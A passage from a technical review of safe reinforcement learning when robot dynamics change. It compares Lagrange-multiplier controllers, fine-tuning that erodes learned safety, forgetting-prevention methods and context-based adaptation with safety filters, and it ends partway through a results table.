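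Their experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. On a button-pressing task with a 12-jointed four-legged robot, the standard rule with K_I = 0.01 made the cost swing repeatedly at limits from 50 to 200, and adding K_P = 1 damped the swings. Raising K_I to 0.1 on this task made the multiplier swing between extremes. On a harder navigation task with the same robot, raising K_I alone also removed the swings in cost, but it reduced the reward. Across four tasks, proportional control reduced the amount by which cost exceeded the limit during training for every K_I below 0.1. These results were the state of the art on Safety Gym in 2020. All of these runs learned from scratch under fixed dynamics, so they show that damping works but not how well the gains would suit a sudden change.

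### Controllers that estimate the disturbance

Active disturbance rejection control, or ADRC, treats every influence on a system other than the controller as one lumped disturbance, which it estimates from recent measurements and cancels. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, apply it to the multiplier. An observer estimates the disturbance from how fast the cost is changing. The controller also compares the cost with a moving reference r(t), which starts at the initial cost and descends smoothly to the budget, so that it doesn't demand the whole correction at once. After substitution, the rule is

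λ = K_P(J_c − r) + K_D(J_c′ − r′) + K_I ∫(J_c − r) dt − r″

where primes denote rates of change. The observer's gain ω and two feedback gains k_p and k_d fix all three coefficients, with K_I = ωk_p.

This is a PID controller around a moving target, so the earlier argument still applies. The reference r starts descending when training starts. If the dynamics change long afterwards without warning, r has already settled at the budget d, and the signed sum is again the required rise in λ divided by K_I. Restarting the reference at the change would make the correction smoother but would permit more violation, because r stays above d as it descends. In the example, with a descent rate of 0.1 per update, the area between r and d adds about 400 units to the 200.

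On RacecarGoal, a simulated driving task, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the cost exceeded the limit during training. With the learning algorithm PPO, the share was 81% for the standard rule, 72% for PID and 47% for ADRC. With TD3, another learning algorithm, the shares were close, at 75%, 73% and 71%. In a separate test with PPO, removing the moving reference raised ADRC's share from 33% to 65%, compared with 79% for PID. The reference is idle after an unannounced change, so the 65% figure is probably the better indication of how much ADRC would help there.

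The results also vary with tuning and between runs. Raising k_p from 0.01 to 1 increased the share of violations from 20% to 70%. The standard rule's share on RacecarGoal with TRPO was 64% in one comparison and 87% in another. A theorem in the paper shows that ADRC has a smaller phase lag than integral control when the observer gain is above a certain value, but the theorem does not compare ADRC with PID. None of the experiments changes the dynamics during training.

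### A multiplier carried over from offline training

The multiplier can also start far too high. Its correct value depends partly on the scale of the reward. If we multiply every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same, but the multiplier it needs is ten times larger. Stooke and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, which made learning on one task nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

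Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, trained a policy on recorded data, then fine-tuned it online, and found that the two stages required very different multipliers. In the BallCircle task, a simulated ball earns reward for moving in a circle, with a cost limit of 20. The offline algorithm BEAR-lag ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while the online algorithm SAC-lag needed only about 0.65. Offline methods add penalties that discourage actions missing from the data, so their multipliers balance a different objective.

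By the signed-sum formula, the standard rule needs about 150,000 units of unused budget to bring λ down from 1,500 to 0.65 with η = 0.01. Since cost can't be negative, each update can contribute at most 20 units, so the descent takes at least 7,500 updates. The policy hardly pursues reward during that time. If λ starts at zero instead, reaching 0.65 takes only 65 units of violation, but the robot incurs them right at the start of fine-tuning.

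The method that Chen and colleagues propose, *Marvel*, has two parts. Before fine-tuning, it re-estimates the future reward and cost of the offline policy under the online objective, using only the recorded data. In BallCircle this raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual future cost from 0.17 to 0.83 on states and actions from the dataset. During fine-tuning, a PID controller with adaptive gains sets the multiplier. If c̄ is the recent average cost, each update multiplies K_P by

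1 + α(c̄ − d)/c̄

for a constant α, and K_I by a similar factor. The gains therefore grow while the cost is over the limit and shrink while it is under, between a tenth and ten times their initial values. K_D grows when the cost fluctuates.

In BallCircle, after pretraining with the offline algorithm CPQ, *Marvel* reached a reward of 580 at a cost of 19.2 within 100 policy updates, each with three episodes of interaction. Fine-tuning the same policy without re-estimating its values gave a reward of 55 at a cost of 0. After pretraining with BEAR-lag, which produced the multiplier of 1,500, *Marvel* reached a reward of 621 at a cost of 19.2, while plain fine-tuning reached 175 at a cost of 102.

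These comparisons mainly measure the value re-estimation, because Chen and colleagues also gave the competing methods the adaptive PID controller. In an ablation of the controller, the cost took much longer to fall with re-estimated values and the standard multiplier rule. With a fixed-gain PID controller, the cost averaged close to the limit but often went well above it. The full method can still produce a cost spike at the start of fine-tuning. On the CarRun task, after BEAR-lag pretraining, the cost was three times the limit after 100 updates and ended just below it after 500.

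The adaptive gains can slow the response to a later change in dynamics. During a long period below the limit, K_I shrinks to a tenth of its initial value, so the integral term at first responds ten times more slowly to a new violation. K_I recovers as the violation continues, but the robot has already incurred the safety cost by then.

### Guarantees when the environment keeps changing

Some theory covers CMDPs whose rewards, constraints and transition probabilities all vary between episodes. Its results depend on a variation budget, which limits how much the environment changes in total. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, define the part for the dynamics as

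B_p = Σ_k Σ_h max |P_{k,h} − P_{k+1,h}|₁

The sum runs over episodes k and steps h, the maximum is over states and actions, and the distance between two next-state distributions is twice their total variation distance. The change in noise level in Ni and Kamgarpour's grid example is 0.3 by this measure. One such change in a 20-step problem uses 6 units of variation budget. A hundred small changes that add up to the same amount also use 6 units, although they would be much easier to track.

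The algorithm relies mainly on restarts, dividing the episodes into blocks and discarding its old estimates at the start of each one. Shorter blocks limit the damage from outdated data but leave less time to learn, so the best length depends on the variation budget. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) assumes this budget is known, along with a second budget for how much the optimal policy changes. The method also requires either a known variation budget for the constraint within each block or a known Slater margin ξ that holds in every episode.

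Over M episodes with finitely many states and actions, the known margin gives a bound of order M^(2/3) on both the violation and the regret, which is the reward lost relative to the best policy of each episode. With block budgets, the learner can trade regret against violation, and the bounds range from order M^(3/4) on both to M^(2/3) on regret and M^(5/6) on violation. In every case, the average regret and violation per episode shrink towards zero if the total variation stays fixed as M grows.

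Like the bound on step-wise violation, these rates are too loose for a robot that has to adapt soon. On the same 7 × 7 grid with 20-step episodes, one change of the size above and a margin of 1, the violation bound exceeds the largest possible total violation for about 300 billion episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The bounds also cover only the signed sum of violations. Ding and Lavaei justify this choice with examples such as energy systems, where supply has to match demand only in the long run.

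Wei and colleagues prove a regret of order K^(4/5) over K episodes with zero constraint violation. Their algorithm tightens the constraint slightly and keeps a "virtual queue", a running total of past shortfalls that acts much like a multiplier. The violation is zero only as an expected signed sum over the whole run, and the theorem applies only when K is large enough. On the same grid, K must exceed 10³¹ even without the logarithmic factor. A second algorithm does not need to know the variation budget in advance. It tries different guesses for the budget and learns which works best, but its regret is higher, of order K^(8/9).

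No algorithm can guarantee small positive violation without some knowledge of the coming changes. Ding and Lavaei call such a guarantee difficult or impossible. Suppose two robots have identical histories, but in the next episode the floor stays dry for one and becomes wet for the other. A given algorithm runs the same policy on both, since their data are the same. If that policy uses the whole budget on the dry floor, it exceeds the budget on the wet one. To avoid this, the algorithm would have to run a policy that is safe on either floor, which requires knowing how slippery the floor might get. If the floor changes without warning every 100 episodes, and the first episode after each change is 20 units over budget, the positive violation grows by at least 20 units per 100 episodes indefinitely. Even a known variation budget limits only the total amount of change, not when it happens.

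### Safety margins that shrink as the policy learns

Training against a stricter budget, d − ε, can also cover the multiplier's errors, with the margin ε shrinking as learning progresses. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) does this with an algorithm called FlexDOME. In episode t, the margin is proportional to t^(−1/6) up to a logarithmic factor, and the learning rate is t^(−5/6). The algorithm also rewards randomness in the policy and pulls the multiplier towards zero, both with strength t^(−1/6). This regularisation damps oscillations that could otherwise exceed the margin.

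The proof bounds the violation in each episode by the learning error plus the bias from the regularisation, minus the margin. FlexDOME's margin shrinks no faster than these errors, so after enough episodes the margin covers them and the violation is zero. Only the early episodes therefore add to the total positive violation, which stays constant over T episodes up to logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms with a guarantee for the latest policy had bounds of order T^(6/7) or T^0.93. The margin also reduces reward, and the regret, counted without cancellation between episodes, is of order T^(5/6).

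The theorem assumes fixed dynamics, and the schedules work poorly when the dynamics change late. By episode 10,000, the margin has shrunk to about a fifth of its initial size and the learning rate is about 0.0005. Raising the multiplier by 2 then takes at least 4,300 units of excess over the tightened budget, compared with about 93 at episode 100. Restarting the schedules would restore a large margin and a fast multiplier, but the algorithm would have to either detect the change first or restart at regular intervals and accept extra caution each time.

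Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. Its violations stayed close to zero, while those of two other primal-dual algorithms kept accumulating. However, they multiplied the theoretical margin by 10⁻⁵ to avoid excessive caution, so the experiment supports the general idea of a shrinking margin more than the guarantee, which relies on the full margin.

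### Setting the weight without a memory of past violations

The standard rule lags because λ is a running total of past excesses. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) instead computes the weight on cost from scratch in each round. Its algorithm estimates the loss and cost of every available choice, then searches, up to a fixed cap, for the smallest weight at which the estimated cost of its next decision is within budget. If the estimated cost is already within budget, the weight is zero.

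In one experiment, a supervisor observes the starting state and payload before each episode, then chooses among six ready-made controllers for a simulated quadrotor. Fast controllers track the target height better but overshoot it more, and the budget limits average overshoot to 1.75 cm. In a second experiment, the supervisor chooses among eight heating and cooling schedules for a building. Pandit and colleagues compared their algorithm with a primal-dual method and a virtual-queue method, both of which set the weight from accumulated signed excesses.

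These two baselines' policies exceeded the budget about four times as often as the new algorithm's on the quadrotor and nine times as often in the building. On the quadrotor, the baselines took about 10,000 episodes to settle, compared with 1,000 for the new algorithm, and more than half of their violation occurred during that phase. The new algorithm's positive violation was six to nine times lower across the two tasks. Its final regret on the quadrotor was also lower, at 57 compared with 94 and 88 for the baselines, so it didn't reduce violation through excess caution.

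A cap on the weight can also keep a policy over budget. The quadrotor task needs a weight of 1.16, and when Pandit and colleagues capped it at 0.1, the average overshoot stayed near 2 cm for the whole run. The same cap left discomfort in the building at almost three times the budget. Any multiplier method with a cap could fail this way after a change in dynamics. For example, if the required weight rises from 1 to 3 and the cap is 2, the policy stays over budget however long it trains.

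Removing the memory shifts the lag to the cost estimates. The quadrotor's supervisor observes the payload before it chooses, so it can draw on earlier flights with similar loads. If the payload were hidden, the estimates would still reflect the old load after a change, and the weight would be wrong until enough new flights had corrected them. The problem is also simpler than reinforcement learning, because the supervisor chooses once per episode and its choice doesn't affect the next episode's conditions. Pandit and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning for future work.

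## How reward-driven fine-tuning erodes learned safety

Multiplier methods keep a cost term in the objective, even when its weight has not caught up with the changed dynamics. Further training on reward alone drops this term, so a policy that met its cost budget may not stay within it as it adapts. If the policy's cost exactly equalled the budget before this training, the first update already raises the cost above the budget.

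### The first-order calculation

Let θ be the policy's parameters. The gradients ∇J_r and ∇J_c are the directions in which expected reward and expected cost rise fastest as θ changes. At a constrained optimum, no small change in θ improves the penalised objective J_r − λ(J_c − d), so its gradient is zero:

∇J_r = λ∇J_c

With a binding budget and a positive λ, the direction that raises reward fastest is therefore also the one that raises cost fastest. A reward-only step of size η moves the parameters by η∇J_r, which equals ηλ∇J_c. (Here η is the step size of the policy, not of the multiplier.) To first order, the change in cost is the inner product of this move with the cost gradient:

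ΔJ_c ≈ ∇J_c · ηλ∇J_c = ηλ|∇J_c|²

With λ = 2, a cost gradient of norm 3 and a step size of η = 0.01, each step adds 0.01 × 2 × 9 = 0.18 to the cost. If the gradients stay constant, 50 steps add 9, so a policy that starts at its cost budget of 25 ends at 34. Each extra unit of cost brings λ = 2 units of reward, so expected reward rises by 18 over the same steps, and the reward curve alone would show steady improvement.

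The drift slows as the reward gradient shrinks, and it stops at a policy that is optimal without a budget. If the budget was never binding, λ and the reward gradient are both zero, and exact reward-only training leaves the policy unchanged. Safety can erode most when meeting the budget required giving up a lot of reward. A policy with a single parameter, such as driving speed, would drift in the same way, so the effect does not depend on neural networks or forgetting.

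### The same step under new dynamics

After a change in dynamics, the old policy is usually no longer an optimum, so the two gradients need not be parallel. Writing g_r and g_c for the new gradients and φ for the angle between them,

ΔJ_c ≈ η g_r · g_c = η|g_r||g_c| cos φ

Before the change, the angle φ was zero and the norms were 6 and 3. If the norms stay the same and φ rises to 60 degrees, the drift halves to 0.09 per step. At 120 degrees, the drift is −0.09, so training on reward alone makes the policy safer. This can happen when violations also reduce reward. If a collision ends the braking robot's run, driving more slowly on a slippery floor may bring both more reward and fewer collisions.

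The drift can also get worse. If the new dynamics double the cost gradient and leave the reward gradient unchanged, each step adds 0.36 to the cost. This drift adds to the jump in cost caused by the change in dynamics. If the unchanged policy's cost rises from 25 to 45 and fine-tuning then adds 9, the total is 54. Running the old policy under the new dynamics without further training separates the two effects.

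### Weights shared between task skill and hazard avoidance

A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so training on common states can change its actions in rare ones. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied this with a simulated robot arm that had to complete four stages in order. The initial policy could do the last two stages but not the first two. While learning the first two, it forgot the last two before reaching them. Its success rate at one of these, pushing an object around a wall, was zero after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning.

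The experiment measured task success, but the same problem arises with avoiding hazards. A cautious policy rarely gets close to a hazard, so the new data it collects contain few examples of how to avoid one.

Forgetting can occur even when nothing in the environment changes. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an agent that learned the video game Pong while a supervisory system blocked catastrophic actions. After the agent mastered the game, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent attempted catastrophic actions less often only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which suggests that forgetting, rather than randomness in the policy, caused the attempts.

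Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) measured this erosion more directly in *SafeAdapt*. They started with policies that chose a safe action in every critical state, where a wrong move could be unsafe, then fine-tuned them on reward in a grid world with the hazards moved. In the Frozen Lake environment, where the agent must avoid holes in the ice, they tested the fine-tuned policy on the original layout. It chose an unsafe action in 12% of the critical states, and only 10% of its episodes were safe.

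Falling into a hole ended the episode without reward, so fine-tuning gave the policy no incentive to fall in. The policy's input identified the layout, so one network could in principle have kept separate behaviour for each layout. The policy therefore probably lost its safe behaviour because the two layouts shared weights.

In a second environment, where the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, the fine-tuned policy was unsafe in 7% of critical states on average. Every episode was still safe because the agent's route avoided those states. Counting violations would not have revealed the decline in safety until some other change led the agent into those states.

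### Outdated critics and unfamiliar states

A safety critic can become inaccurate even if the policy's weights stay the same. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to estimate the probability of future failure after each action, then kept it fixed while they fine-tuned the policy. A filter rejected actions whose estimated failure probability was above a threshold. Their safety guarantee assumes that the critic is exact and that its training data cover every state and action that occurs during fine-tuning.

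A change in friction can violate the first assumption. A critic trained on the braking robot at friction 0.8 correctly estimates zero risk for driving at 2 m/s and braking 0.4 m from an obstacle. At friction 0.4 the robot collides every time, but the critic's estimate stays at zero, so the filter still allows the action.

In one experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.3 m/s, then fine-tuned it to reach 0.4 m/s. The robot fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning, while a policy trained without the critic fell about three times as often. The method also worked with higher foot friction, although a slippery floor would have been a more demanding test.

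*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares a critic that evaluates states predicted by a model of the original dynamics with one that evaluates the current state and action directly. The model-based critic did clearly worse under changed dynamics, because the model no longer predicted the next state correctly. The direct critic avoids this error, but it also learned from old data, so its estimates can still be out of date.

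Critic errors can make a policy too cautious as well as less safe. With the offline critics that Chen and colleagues studied, the fine-tuned policy avoided actions missing from the recorded data even when they were safe and earned high reward. Critic errors early in fine-tuning can push the policy in either direction.

A policy may also enter states in which it never learned caution. A robot that loses a leg has to crawl, and its experience of walking may be of little use in judging how fast it can crawl safely. Running the fine-tuned policy under the old dynamics helps distinguish this problem from forgetting. If the policy violates the constraint there as well, fine-tuning has probably damaged its earlier behaviour. If it stays safe there, unfamiliar states or an outdated critic are more likely causes.

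### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, tries to prevent forgetting by making some weights harder to change. After training on one task, it saves the weights θ* and estimates how important each one is. During later training, it minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (κ/2) Σ_i F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²

where L_new is the loss on the new task and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance F_i is an estimate of the Fisher information, computed from N recorded states s_n and actions a_n:

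F_i ≈ (1/N) Σ_n (∂ log π_θ*(a_n | s_n)/∂θ_i)²

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) counts a weight as important if a small change to it would strongly alter the probabilities of the recorded actions. EWC therefore protects the old behaviour in the recorded states, whether or not that behaviour was safe. Weights that matter only near a rarely visited hazard get little protection.

The penalty slows the drift in the first-order example but doesn't prevent it. Suppose κF_i is the same for every weight and the reward and cost gradients stay constant. The policy stops changing when the penalty's gradient cancels the reward gradient, and its cost is then above budget by λ|∇J_c|²/(κF), or 18/(κF). With κF = 1, the excess eventually reaches 18. After 50 steps it is 7.1, compared with 9 without the penalty. Limiting the final excess to 1 requires κF = 18, and a penalty that strong would also limit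 useful adaptation.

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, proposed Safe EWC. It trains on the reward r − βc, where c is the cost and β = 5, and adds the standard EWC penalty, so it protects behaviour that already reflects the cost. The weight β acts as a fixed Lagrange multiplier. Since the formula contains no budget, it penalises cost even when the policy is well below its limit.

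*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) presents a second variant, Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC). CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged and divides each sample's contribution to F_i by 1 + c_n, where c_n is the sample's cost. This protects weights associated with low-cost behaviour and makes the others easier to change, but it gives the policy no incentive to change them in a safer direction. When the cost of a step is either 0 or 1, an unsafe sample's contribution is only halved.

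### Experiments with missing legs

Both studies used two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The robots earned reward for running forward, and each time step above a fixed speed limit had a cost of 1. Every million training steps, the researchers removed or restored legs. The cheetah lost its front or back leg, and the ant lost either its front pair or its back pair. The studies call each configuration a task, but the goal and speed limit stayed the same while the dynamics changed.

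The 2025 study compared Safe EWC with two other methods over 8 million steps and five seeds. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits each update so that the estimated cost stays within budget. PPO with EWC has only the reward and the EWC penalty in its objective. On the intact cheetah, PPO with EWC reached a reward of 4,690 with a total cost of 25,044 per visit to that configuration. CPO reached 2,034 with a cost of 787, and Safe EWC reached 2,693 with a cost of 680. When the cheetah returned to this configuration, reward had fallen by 47% with CPO, 26% with PPO with EWC, and 20% with Safe EWC.

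The 2026 study repeated the leg removals in a different order and added a simulated robot arm. The arm had to close a faucet, press a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, all without tipping a coffee mug. Each cell in the table gives final reward (success rate for the arm), total cost and forgetting. Forgetting is the drop in performance between visits to a task, as a share of the performance gained in training.

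| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 / 7,368 / 0.24 | 3,282 / 9,181 / 0.02 | 89% / 112,210 / 0.44 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 496 / 0.59 | 2,709 / 886 / 0.30 | 85% / 68,818 / 0.56 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 / 6,423 / 0.24 | 3,645 / 11,062 / 0.01 | 88% / 130,253 / 0.37 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 393 / 0.18 | 2,690 / 312 / 0.05 | 14% / 25,014 / 0.07 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 / 6,294 / 0.22 | 3,740 / 11,209 / 0.01 | 79% / 126,259 / 0.51 |

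EWC alone did little to improve safety. It reduced PPO's cost by 13% on the cheetah and raised it by 20% on the ant, and both differences are smaller than the standard deviations. CF-EWC gave almost the same costs as ordinary EWC. But these policies had never learned the speed limit, so the comparison doesn't test whether EWC can preserve safe behavior that a policy has already learned.

Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost of the five methods in all three environments. On the cheetah, including this cost in the reward reduced it by a factor of 16 for PPO with EWC. But neither study tested the modified reward without EWC, so we can't tell how much EWC's weight protection contributed.

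Constrained learning doesn't always increase forgetting, even though CPO forgot a lot. On the cheetah, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier had the same forgetting score as plain PPO, 0.24. CPO uses a different base algorithm, and it also learned faster on the ant, so it had more performance to lose. The other methods were still improving on the ant late in the sequence, so their low forgetting scores there are weak evidence of retention.

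For ordinary changes in friction, forgetting may matter less than these results suggest. In their 2025 study, Coursey and colleagues removed legs because a single policy could learn to handle all the changes in mass or friction they tried. The total cost is also summed over a full million steps per visit, without subtracting the budget, so it can't show how far a policy exceeded its limit just after the change.

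### Rising cost under an unchanged safety rule

Violations can increase even when the safety rule stays the same, as the robot arm experiment shows. The mug stood between the arm and its goal, and the cost was always the mug's tilt in degrees. CPO's cost spiked when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned later in the sequence. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its constraint when the reward changes, even though the safety-relevant states are the same. They recommend that future methods retain constraints explicitly.

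The first-order derivation doesn't directly explain the spikes, because CPO kept its constraint throughout. Forgetting is plausible, since the policy had practised avoiding the mug in positions that varied between episodes. But a new goal also leads the arm along different paths, so the arm may have approached the mug in ways it had rarely tried. Testing the policy on the faucet task just after the switch would help distinguish the two explanations.

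Safe EWC avoided the spike, but it completed only 14% of the tasks, so it may have avoided tipping mugs by barely moving the arm. The fixed weight was probably too large for this environment. With β = 5, a fallen mug takes 450 off the reward at every step, while a robot that breaks the speed limit loses only 5.

### Keeping the cost term

Even an outdated cost term can remove much of the drift. Suppose that after the dynamics change, the reward gradient is three times the cost gradient, but the multiplier on the cost term is still 2. If the cost gradient has norm 3 and η = 0.01, training on reward alone would add 0.27 to the cost per step. The old multiplier reduces this to 0.01 × (3 − 2) × 9 = 0.09. A multiplier that adjusts during training can remove the rest over time.

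This remedy has the best evidence after a change in dynamics. In the 2026 leg-removal experiments, CPO and two multiplier methods had total costs 89% to 93% lower than PPO's on both robots. They also earned less reward, as expected under a speed limit. The method requires the robot to keep measuring cost after the change.

How the cost enters training also matters. In an ablation on the cheetah, Coursey and colleagues added β times the cost to the loss function instead of subtracting it from the reward. The reported reward, forgetting and cost, including their standard deviations, were identical to those of PPO with EWC. They suggest that the penalty was too weak. A simpler explanation is that a recorded cost is constant with respect to the policy's weights, so adding it to the loss leaves the gradient unchanged. In that case, the ablation does not test a properly differentiated cost term.

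### Staying close to the old policy

On Frozen Lake, EWC preserved some of the safety that plain fine-tuning lost. With EWC, 94% of critical states had a safe action, compared with 88% under plain fine-tuning, and 60% of episodes on the old layout were safe, compared with 10%. Some runs still lost their safety, because a strong enough reward can outweigh the EWC penalty.

Anisimov and colleagues replace the penalty with a hard limit. They first list the safe actions in every critical state. If a state has n safe actions with a combined probability above n/(n + 1), at least one of them is more likely than any unsafe action, so a policy that always picks its most probable action is safe there. *SafeAdapt* computes a range for each weight within which this condition holds in every critical state, and clips the weights to these ranges after each update.

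The guarantee requires a finite set of states and actions, complete labels for unsafe actions, a safe action in every critical state and a starting policy that already passes the test. On the original Frozen Lake layout, all critical states and episodes stayed safe, and the policy still learned the new layout perfectly. On the largest grid (8 × 8), the policy did slightly worse on the new layout than the unprotected methods.

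The certificate covers only the original environment, so it is less useful after the dynamics change. Labels collected on a dry floor, for example, may mark braking from 2 m/s at 0.4 m from an obstacle as safe. The hard limit would then preserve this braking behaviour, which causes collisions on a wet floor. Any penalty for leaving the old policy has this problem, so such penalties are most useful for preserving caution that still applies, such as steering away from walls.

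Fine-tuning can also penalise changes in the policy's actions instead of its weights. Wołczyk and colleagues compared the old and new policies' actions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One version compares them in states saved from the original training, and the other in states that the current policy visits.

Saved states worked better when the policy had to learn an early stage before it could use an old skill. The robot arm completed all four stages 80% of the time with them. Comparing actions only in current states failed on this task because it held the policy to the old policy's poor behaviour in the early stages. Saved states are probably also better for rare hazards, which current data may not include. These experiments kept the dynamics fixed and changed the task or the part of it that the policy faced, and they measured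 performance but not safety.

### Replaying old cost data

Replay mixes old experience into new training. In the 2026 study, half of each training batch on the cheetah came from a buffer of up to 5 million past steps. The total cost was 667, less than a tenth of PPO's, but the reward was 505, about a quarter of PPO's. The cheetah ran so slowly that the low cost is weak evidence that replay preserved safety. On the ant and the arm, the method ran out of memory. Its training objective also contained no cost term, so the experiment didn't test replaying cost data after a change in dynamics.

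Old cost data can remain partly valid when the dynamics change. If touching an obstacle costs 1 on every floor, old records still label unsafe states correctly. But their transitions may be wrong, because the braking robot needs twice as much distance to stop at friction 0.4 as at 0.8. A critic trained on the old transitions would underestimate the risk, so replay would need to keep the cost labels and replace the transitions.

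## Inferring the new dynamics from recent experience

A controller that adapts by estimating the hidden parameter doesn't change its weights, so adapting can't erase what it has learned about safety. A context encoder computes the estimate from the latest states and actions. The policy takes the estimate as an input, and a safety filter can use it to predict the state each action would lead to.

A robot can infer the new dynamics from the difference between the movement it commands and the movement it gets. Until the estimate reflects the change, both the policy and the filter act on the old dynamics.

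### Physical parameters or a learned context

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gave this approach its usual two-stage form, called Rapid Motor Adaptation. In the first stage, a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk using 17 numbers that a real robot lacks: the mass and position of the payload, the strength of each of 12 motors, the friction and the terrain height. An encoder compresses these into eight numbers, and reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.

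In the second stage, a second network, called the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator provides the correct values, so the module can be trained by supervised learning. The training data come from runs in which the policy uses the module's imperfect estimates. Otherwise the data would include only smooth walking, and the module might fail when the robot stumbled. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second.

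The eight numbers in the learned context have no fixed physical meaning, which was an advantage. In simulated tests with changing parameters, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes with the learned context and in 56.5% with an estimate of the physical parameters. A policy with access to the true context succeeded in 76.2%, and a single policy trained for all conditions without any estimate succeeded in 62.4%. Kumar and colleagues argue that exact physical values are hard to recover and unnecessary, since different values may require the same action.

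*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results from estimating physical parameters. Its module estimates the trunk mass and properties of each joint, such as range of motion. In simulation, policies using either this estimate or a learned context performed close to one given the true values. The team chose the physical version for a real Unitree Go2 because people can inspect its estimates. Only the joint ranges and trunk mass varied in the module's training data, and these are probably easier to tell apart than 17 quantities that all vary at once.

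After an abrupt change, the Go2's estimates settled in about 0.4 seconds. The module's window holds 20 steps at 50 steps per second, so data from before the change also take 0.4 seconds to leave it. Longer windows gave more accurate estimates, up to about 50 steps, but Li and colleagues accepted some error to gain efficiency.

Even with fast estimation, the robot often failed. With a 5 kg payload on the 15.7 kg robot, five of ten trials succeeded with adaptation and none without. With one leg restricted to 30% of its normal range, eight trials succeeded with adaptation and two without. At 10% of the normal range, three succeeded with adaptation and none without. The change was present from the start of all these trials. For changes in the middle of a walk, the paper shows representative runs.

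Both methods train the policy on a reward that includes penalties, for example for jerky movement or reaching joint limits, but neither enforces a budget on the total cost. If each failed trial had a cost of 1, the Go2's expected cost with the 5 kg payload would be 0.5 with adaptation and 1 without. Both would exceed a budget of 0.1.

### Planning with an uncertain model in CASRL

One way to add a constraint is to adapt a model of the dynamics and plan with it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this with CASRL, in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*. CASRL predicts the next state by adding a learned correction to the output of a prior model. The prior model comes from a simulator or from physics and ignores the context. A neural network computes the correction from every transition so far in the current episode. The network outputs a distribution,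 so its predictions can vary widely while it has little data.

At each step, CASRL samples many action sequences and simulates several trajectories for each. It subtracts a penalty λ for every step at which the probability of an unsafe state exceeds a limit δ. The penalty is a constant at least as large as the greatest possible reward over the task. If the reward is at most 1 per step over 200 steps, λ is at least 200, so avoiding a single predicted violation is worth at least as much as all the reward. CASRL then ranks the sequences by their average result in the worst cases, which favours caution when the model is uncertain.

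The same limit also applies to the prior model's predictions, to guard against violations while the learned correction is inaccurate. Chen and colleagues report that this reduced violations, especially early in training. How much it helps after the dynamics change depends on how well the prior model fits the new dynamics.

In one test, a cart had to swing up a pole while keeping the pole's angle between −10 and 225 degrees. The pole's length and the masses of the cart and pole changed between episodes. CASRL assumes the dynamics change only between episodes, so it can safely discard its old context at the start of each one. It has no such reset for a change during an episode.

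### A safety filter tuned on real data in SafeDPA

*Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2023) combined Rapid Motor Adaptation with a safety filter. Its method, SafeDPA, trains the encoder together with a dynamics model in simulation before training the policy. The order matters because a context good enough for choosing actions may be too coarse for predicting states. In early experiments, a context learned from reward alone did not give accurate predictions.

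Next, an adaptation module learns to infer the context from recent data. The module and the dynamics model are then trained further on a small amount of real data. For a model race car, these data came from driving in circles on an empty floor. There were 0.1% as many real samples as the 20 million simulated ones, or about 17 minutes of driving at 20 samples a second. After this training, the dynamics model predicted real movements about ten times as accurately as before.

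During deployment, the filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

h(x′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) + ε

where h is positive in safe states, x is the current state and x′ is the predicted next one. The number η sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary, and ε is a margin for prediction error. Suppose h is the distance to an obstacle, the car is 0.4 m away, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. The next distance must be at least 0.37 m, which at 20 steps a second limits the approach to 0.6 m/s.

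Xiao and colleagues prove that the car stays in the safe set if ε exceeds the combined worst-case error of the dynamics model and the context estimate. The proof assumes that these error bounds hold in every state and that an action satisfying the condition exists. Just after a change, the context error is as large as the change itself, so a margin based on errors from ordinary driving would be too small.

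In the real-world tests, the car had to pass an obstacle, sometimes while dragging a box or a chair that appeared in neither the simulation nor the tuning data. The table gives the share of safe runs.

| Method | Box | Chair | No load |
|---|---|---|---|
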